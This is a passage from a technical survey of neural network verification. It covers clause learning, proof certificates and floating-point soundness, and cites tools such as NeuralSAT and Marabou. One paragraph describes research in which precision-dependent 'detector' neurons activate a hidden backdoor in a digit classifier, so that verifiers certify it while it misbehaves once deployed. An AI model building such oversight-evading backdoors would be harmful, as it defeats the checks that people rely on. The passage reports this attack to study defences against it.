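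Leaving a neuron out of a clause doubles the number of patterns the clause forbids. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves a general rule for finding these shorter clauses. If a weighted sum of inequalities gives a contradiction, the phases that supplied those inequalities cannot all hold in a counterexample.

Conflicts also show how far back the search can go. Suppose it had fixed neurons 2, 1 and 3, in that order. After the conflict between neurons 2 and 3, it can return to the point just after the split on neuron 2 and make neuron 3 inactive there, which covers both phases of neuron 1. Returning past several splits at once is called back-jumping, and Reluplex uses it too. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search eight splits deep that finds a contradiction caused by the fifth split. It can undo splits eight, seven and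 six without trying their other phases.

### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex loses much of the benefit of clause learning because it moves the choice of phases out of the SAT solver's formula. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, represents each neuron's phase by a true-or-false variable, as eager splitting does. After each choice, it also solves a linear program and propagates bounds through the network, which may refute the partial pattern or fix more phases, so it doesn't have to enumerate complete patterns.

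An example from Duong and colleagues shows how old clauses can produce a new one. Suppose the search has these four:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

The search makes neuron 5 inactive at its third split and neuron 1 active at its sixth. The clauses then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which violates the last clause. Tracing these steps backwards shows that the choices for neurons 1 and 5 are enough to cause the conflict. NeuralSAT therefore derives the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active" without any arithmetic. It adds this clause and returns to the third split, where neuron 5 is still inactive, so neuron 1 must be inactive too.

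NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 branches or 50 seconds, in case its early splits were poor choices. A restart discards the splits but keeps the learned clauses, which remain true whatever the order of splitting. When Duong and colleagues tested it on 60 difficult image-classification queries, all unsat, NeuralSAT solved 58 with up to three restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of restarting with saved clauses, not the benefit of clause learning itself.

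On the largest network tested, with 62,464 ReLUs, the learned clauses averaged 16 phases. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause can block 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns. That is only one in 65,536 of all patterns, so a search needs many clauses of this length, or shorter ones, to eliminate most of them.

NeuralSAT came fourth of 13 tools in the main track of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It returned unsat on 1,639 queries, the third-highest number. The winner, α,β-CROWN, returned unsat on 1,982 and also learns from refuted cases, but through cutting planes.

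### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Users often ask a series of similar questions about one network. For example, a program may try one limit after another to find the largest change to an image that leaves its label the same. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the conflict clauses from earlier queries and load them into a SAT solver for later ones.

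A clause learned from an old query remains valid for a new one if both concern the same network and the new query's allowed inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the old query's. Any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, with the same activation pattern. So if the old query had no counterexample with a certain combination of phases, the new one has none either.

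In the running example, a verifier can refute the pattern 1111 for the query y ≤ −0.1 because the output there is 2 − 2·x1 and x1 is at most 1. The resulting clause stays valid if a later query narrows both inputs to between −0.5 and 0.5. It becomes false if a later query raises their upper limit to 2, because (1.05, 0) has the pattern 1111 and an output of −0.1.

A search for the largest safe change can therefore reuse clauses only from queries with a larger limit. If such a query was unsat, all smaller limits are also safe and need no further queries. The useful clauses come from queries that found a counterexample or timed out, since these may have ruled out many cases before stopping.

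Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on three tasks. The last column gives the number of times a reused clause ruled out a case or fixed a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded per task | Effects per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change for 1,000 images of digits | 315.6 s on average, 160 solved | 233.5 s on average, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
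| 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, with input regions divided after a timeout | 84.1 s on average, 489 solved | 43.9 s on average, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Features that suffice to fix the label of a traffic sign, for 70 images | 848.52 features on average | 844.21 features on average | 92.14 | 2.30 |

The first two tasks ran 1.35 and 1.92 times as fast. Docking suits the method because each part of a divided region lies inside the original region, so every clause carries over. In the traffic-sign task, only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts in queries that later ones could inherit from, and the final sets of features were almost the same size.

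Most of the recorded clauses had no effect. One likely reason is that the implementation does not look for smaller conflicts, so a clause may list splits that did not contribute to the failure. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to future work because finding the smallest conflicts takes extra computation.

### When lazy search still visits exponentially many cases

Neither lazy splitting nor clause learning removes the exponential worst case. Take a network with d inputs between −1 and 1 that computes

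y = |x1| + |x2| + … + |x_d|,

using the two ReLUs max(0, xᵢ) and max(0, −xᵢ) for each input. The query y ≥ d + 0.5 is unsat, because y is at most d.

Each of the two ReLUs for an input can output up to 1, so a verifier that uses only the linear equations and the upper and lower bounds of each variable can only bound their sum by 2. Splitting on either ReLU fixes the sign of the input, which makes one of the two inactive and lowers the bound to 1. After k inputs have fixed signs, the upper bound on y is 2d − k. This falls below d + 0.5 only when k = d, so the verifier has to refute all 2ᵈ combinations of signs, which is 1,048,576 for 20 inputs.

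Clause learning does not help here. Every conflict involves the signs of all d inputs, so each clause learned from a refuted case rules out only one combination of signs. The triangle relaxation solves this example immediately because it limits the sum of the two ReLU outputs for each input to at most 1. But better relaxations can't make every query easy, because verification is NP-hard.

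## What a sat answer returns and what an unsat answer rests on

When the answer is sat, the verifier can return an input that anyone with a copy of the network can test. An unsat answer comes with no such input, so anyone who relies on it must either trust the whole search or check a proof of the answer.

### The counterexamples in a feasible pattern

For the query y ≥ 0.9, the solutions of the linear program for pattern 1101 form the polygon

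0.45 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5, |x2| ≤ x1.

Every point in it is a counterexample. A linear program solver returns one, such as (0.48, 0.1), with a value for every neuron. Running the network forward on this point confirms the values. The first layer has z1 = 0.58 and z2 = 0.38, so a1 + a2 = 0.96. The second has z3 = −0.04 and z4 = 1.96, so a3 = 0 and a4 = 1.96. The output is 1.96 − 0 − 1 = 0.96.

The pattern also gives the formula y = 2·x1 for the output near this input. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises y by 0.02, and small changes to x2 have no effect. The formula holds until some pre-activation changes sign. As x1 increases, z3 reaches zero at x1 = 0.5, beyond which the pattern is 1111 and y = 2 − 2·x1. The output then stays at or above 0.9 until x1 = 0.55, so across the two patterns y is at least 0.9 on the strip 0.45 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.55, |x2| ≤ x1.

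Four other patterns have solutions. Patterns 1001 and 1011 continue the strip upwards into the part of the square where 0.9 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1.1 and x2 ≥ x1. Patterns 0101 and 0111 continue it downwards as a mirror image. Each of the three pieces has an area of 0.1, and the input square has an area of 4, so 7.5% of the allowed inputs violate the requirement.

### Collecting all the violations

Some tools compute the whole set of violations instead of stopping at one. They push a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and cut it wherever a ReLU changes phase. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the set entering a ReLU layer is a union of polyhedra, so is the set leaving it. The set of all possible outputs is therefore a union of polyhedra.

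To find the violating inputs, a tool must record which inputs produced each piece. Star sets, one of the representations covered in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), make this easy. In the form needed here, a star set consists of an affine formula for the current layer's values and a list of inequalities defining the inputs for which the formula holds. A weighted sum changes only the formula. At a ReLU layer, the tool makes one copy of the star set for each pattern of phases, adds the matching sign conditions to that copy's inequalities, and sets the inactive neurons to zero in its formula.

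In the running example, the tool starts with the square as one star set, and the first layer splits it into four. The star set with both neurons active has the outputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and its inputs satisfy |x2| ≤ x1. The second layer splits this star set at x1 = 0.5. The tool finishes with seven star sets, one for each non-empty cell. On six of them y ranges from 0 to 1, and on the seventh it is always 0, so the network's outputs are exactly the numbers from 0 to 1. Therefore y ≥ 0.9 is satisfiable and y ≤ −0.1 is not. Adding y ≥ 0.9 to each star set's inequalities gives the six polygons of violating inputs.

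Exact collection requires a piece for every cell that meets the input set, which is too many for large networks. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes inner and outer approximations of the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. The inner approximation contains only inputs that lead to those outputs, and the outer one contains all such inputs.

Linear relaxations are enough to produce both outer and inner approximations. If neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is open, then y = 2·x1 − 2·a3. Since a3 is never negative, y is at most 2·x1, so every violation in this part of the square has x1 ≥ 0.45, which gives an outer approximation. For an inner approximation, we restrict x1 to between 0.45 and 0.55. Then z3 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the upper side of the triangle gives a3 ≤ x1 − 0.45, so y ≥ 0.9. This proves, without splitting neuron 3, that the whole strip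 consists of violations.

Zhang and colleagues use such approximations to check whether a network behaves correctly on a required proportion of a region, such as at least 90%. The running example meets this 90% requirement because y < 0.9 holds on 92.5% of the square.

### Points that satisfy only a relaxation

A forward pass shows whether a counterexample is spurious and, if it is, which ReLUs had wrong outputs in the relaxation. The table shows this check for the earlier spurious counterexample at x = (−1, 0).

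| Quantity | Relaxed solution | Forward pass | Does the relaxed solution satisfy a = max(0, z)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1, a1 | −1, 0.5 | −1, 0 | No |
| z2, a2 | −1, 0.5 | −1, 0 | No |
| z3, a3 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | Yes |
| z4, a4 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| y | 1 | 0 | |

The forward pass gives y = 0, so (−1, 0) is not a counterexample. The last column shows that the fault is in neurons 1 and 2, so they are natural candidates for the next split. Neuron 4 also has the wrong value, but only because its inputs from the first layer were wrong, so splitting it would not help.

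A relaxed solution can violate a ReLU constraint even when its input is a true counterexample. At x = (0.5, 0), the relaxation allows a1 = 0.6, although the true value is 0.5. With a2 = 0.5 and a3 = 0.1, this gives y = 0.9, a solution to the relaxed program that violates neuron 1's constraint. The network's true output at this input is 1, which also satisfies the query. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic procedure that returns sat only if the solution satisfies every ReLU constraint, and otherwise splits. Also running the network on the solution's input can find such counterexamples without those splits.

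### When rounding changes the answer

A forward pass on a computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of binary digits and round the rest. This matters most for violations with no margin. The output of the running example can be written as

y = 1 − |a1 + a2 − 1|,

so the query y ≥ 1 holds only where a1 + a2 is exactly 1. These inputs form a bent line with no area. An error in the computed sum can make a point on the line miss the threshold, or make a point beside it meet the threshold.

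With the narrower inputs x2 = 1 and 2⁻³⁰ ≤ x1 ≤ 0.1, the same query is unsat over the real numbers, because y = 1 − x1 is always below 1. But 32-bit arithmetic keeps only 24 significant binary digits. At x1 = 2⁻³⁰ it rounds x1 + x2 to 1, and the network outputs exactly 1, so the query is sat. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same input gives 1 − 2⁻³⁰, which is not a violation.

The order of additions also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries and graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order can change with the number of inputs processed together.

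In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to attack verifiers. They added "detector" neurons to a digit classifier, built from sums like the one above, whose output depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. In chosen environments, the detector switches on a backdoor that changes the predictions. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly on a graphics processor in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when given one image at a time on the same processor.

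They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A verifier whose guarantees covered the deployed network would have certified none of the images. Every configuration failed on the network that detects precision. Of the three networks that detect the order of addition, every configuration passed on the easiest and failed on the hardest.

Szász and colleagues stress that exact arithmetic in the verifier would not fix this, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one that runs. However, they deliberately built their networks to be malicious, and the backdoor in the hardest one never switched on in the eight environments they tried. The experiment shows that a real-arithmetic proof does not protect against someone who controls the weights, but it does not estimate how often ordinary networks go wrong.

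### Verifying the floating-point computation

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both situations, starting from an existing certifier that works in exact arithmetic and whose code had been formally verified. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. If the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε, no input change of size up to ε can alter the label in real arithmetic.

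For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, a search found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe at the usual ε. It found false certificates for other inputs, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This barely changed the real-valued function but greatly enlarged the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates.

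Murray's method adds a second allowance to the required lead, which is a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs at any input within ε. The method rejects every certificate that the searches refuted and takes milliseconds per image. The extra allowance also makes it reject some correct certificates, but only a few except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recover most of them. The guarantee assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest available number. The method is not a complete verifier, since an input that fails the check may still be safe.

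Another option is to verify the program that implements the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 small C programs containing activation functions, layers or whole networks. On average the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

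### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Competition organisers face the rounding problem whenever a tool returns sat. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the query's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that this changes the question. The running example has no output below 0, so y ≤ −0.001 is unsat. If inputs could exceed their limits by 0.001, the point (1.0005, 0) would pass, because its output is −0.001. One tool could then prove unsat while another returned an accepted counterexample.

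The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on inputs. The organisers ignore any output values that the tool supplies and run the network themselves, with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on an ordinary processor. The result falls into one of these classes:

| Input constraints | Output constraints | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Met exactly | Met exactly | Full points, and tools that answered unsat can lose points |
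| Met exactly | Missed by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but no penalty for tools that answered unsat |
| Not met, or met exactly | Any result if the inputs fail; otherwise missed by more than 10⁻⁴ | Not accepted |

Suppose the query is y ≥ 1.00005. The point (0.5, 0) gives an output of 1, which misses the threshold by 0.00005. A tool that returns (0.5, 0) gets full points, and a tool that answers unsat, which is correct over the real numbers, also keeps its points. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

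The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also rounds. For the narrow query above, a 32-bit reference run at x1 = 2⁻³⁰, x2 = 1 would output exactly 1, so the rule would accept the point in full and count a valid real-arithmetic proof of unsat as wrong. Using a fixed software version makes such verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the implementation.

### Farkas' lemma

An unsat answer requires the verifier to refute every branch of its search. Each refutation says that a system of linear inequalities has no solution, and a short list of numbers can prove it. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists:

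*A system Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.*

A system of linear inequalities has no solution if we can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them so that all variables cancel and a false statement remains, because any solution would also satisfy the sum. Conversely, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that such multipliers exist for every infeasible system.

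For the query y ≤ −0.1, the leaf 1111 requires 2 − 2·x1 ≤ −0.1, or −2·x1 ≤ −2.1. The query also requires x1 ≤ 1. With multipliers 1 and 2, the sum is

−2·x1 + 2·x1 ≤ −2.1 + 2, or 0 ≤ −0.1.

The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate. Checking it takes a few multiplications and additions, with no search. The checker can derive the formula 2 − 2·x1 from the network's weights, so it doesn't have to take the formula on trust. Alternatively, the certificate can include multipliers for the network's equations, and these multipliers may be negative.

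*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that an infeasible system in d dimensions has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. When every neuron is written as a formula in the inputs, a certificate for a leaf of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs therefore needs at most six inequalities.

Solvers usually compute multipliers in floating-point arithmetic, so the variables may not cancel exactly. Isac and colleagues use a version of the lemma that allows for this when every variable has bounds. If the second multiplier above were 1.99, the sum would be −0.01·x1 ≤ −0.11. Since x1 is at most 1, the left side is at least −0.01, so the inequality still cannot hold.

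### A proof for the whole search

A proof tree combines these certificates. It has the same shape as the verifier's search tree, with a case split at each inner node and a certificate at each leaf. For y ≤ −0.1, the four leaves found earlier have these certificates, each of which gives 0 ≤ −0.1:

| Leaf | Inequalities | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| \*\*01 | a1 + a2 ≤ −0.1, −a1 ≤ 0, −a2 ≤ 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
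| 0\*11 | −a2 ≤ −2.1, a2 ≤ 2 | 1, 1 |
| 1011 | −x1 − x2 ≤ −2.1, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1111 | −2·x1 ≤ −2.1, x1 ≤ 1 | 1, 2 |

The proof also needs two facts that hold before any split, that neuron 4 is always active and that a2 ≤ 2. The inequalities x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 give z2 ≤ 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 cannot output more than 2. Adding linear inequalities cannot justify the step from z2 ≤ 2 to a2 ≤ 2, because it depends on the ReLU. The proof records the bound on a2 as a lemma, with the multipliers for z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that gives a2 ≤ 2.

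A checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that every split includes both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. If someone left out the leaf 0\*11, every remaining certificate would still be valid, but the check on splits would fail.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to create the first neural network verifier that produces such proofs. The simplex method already combines equations as it runs, so the extension records which combination led to each bound. On 113 unsat queries about the ACAS Xu networks, recording proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs contained over 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. A more precise solver, cvc5, then showed that all 77 leaves were infeasible, so the unsat answers were right despite the faulty certificates.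 For the experiment, Isac and colleagues switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, and the proofs did not cover its preprocessing.

### Proof sizes and independent checkers

Storing every lemma takes a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that an average ACAS Xu proof contained 302,021 vectors of multipliers. Its method traces each contradiction back to the lemmas it used and deletes the rest. It also deletes lemmas that a contradiction used but does not need. For example, if a sum comes to −2 and a lemma contributes −1 of that, the sum is still negative without the lemma.

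Together, these steps reduced the average number of vectors to 52,890 and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer. Memory had been the more serious limit, as the original version ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of 180 queries. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of queries proved unsat from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

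A proof can also leave out the multipliers. In the format of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), a proof is a list of refuted partial patterns. For the running example, the list would contain \*\*0\*, 0\*1\*, 101\* and 111\*. The checker confirms that these cover all 16 patterns and solves each case again, using a mixed-integer program for the open ReLUs. Since the format does not depend on how a verifier computes its bounds, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can produce these proofs.

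With a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of 400 problems, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker. Part of that difference comes from the verifiers rather than the checkers. The median proof had 36 leaves for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN. The new checker has about 800 lines of code, while each of these verifiers has about 20,000. But the checker relies on the commercial solver Gurobi, so a user must also trust Gurobi's floating-point calculations.

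Marabou's own checker raises a similar concern because it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) instead wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker itself correct. Similarly, *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check certificates from external solvers against a formal definition of the network. These checkers remove the need to trust the verifier, but a certificate for the real-valued network does not cover rounding when the network runs.

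### Short witnesses and long proofs

A sat answer about an ACAS Xu network needs only five input values, and every sat query has some counterexample of polynomial size. The proof of an unsat answer grows with the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons.

A better proof format may not remove this difference. If every unsat query had a polynomial-length proof that an algorithm could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out that whether the two classes are equal is a major open question, and most complexity theorists expect them to differ.

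For a particular query, though, the length of the proof depends heavily on which steps the checker accepts. For the earlier unsat query about |x1| + … + |x20|, a proof that uses only bounds on single variables needs 1,048,576 leaves, while a proof that may also use the triangle inequalities needs one.
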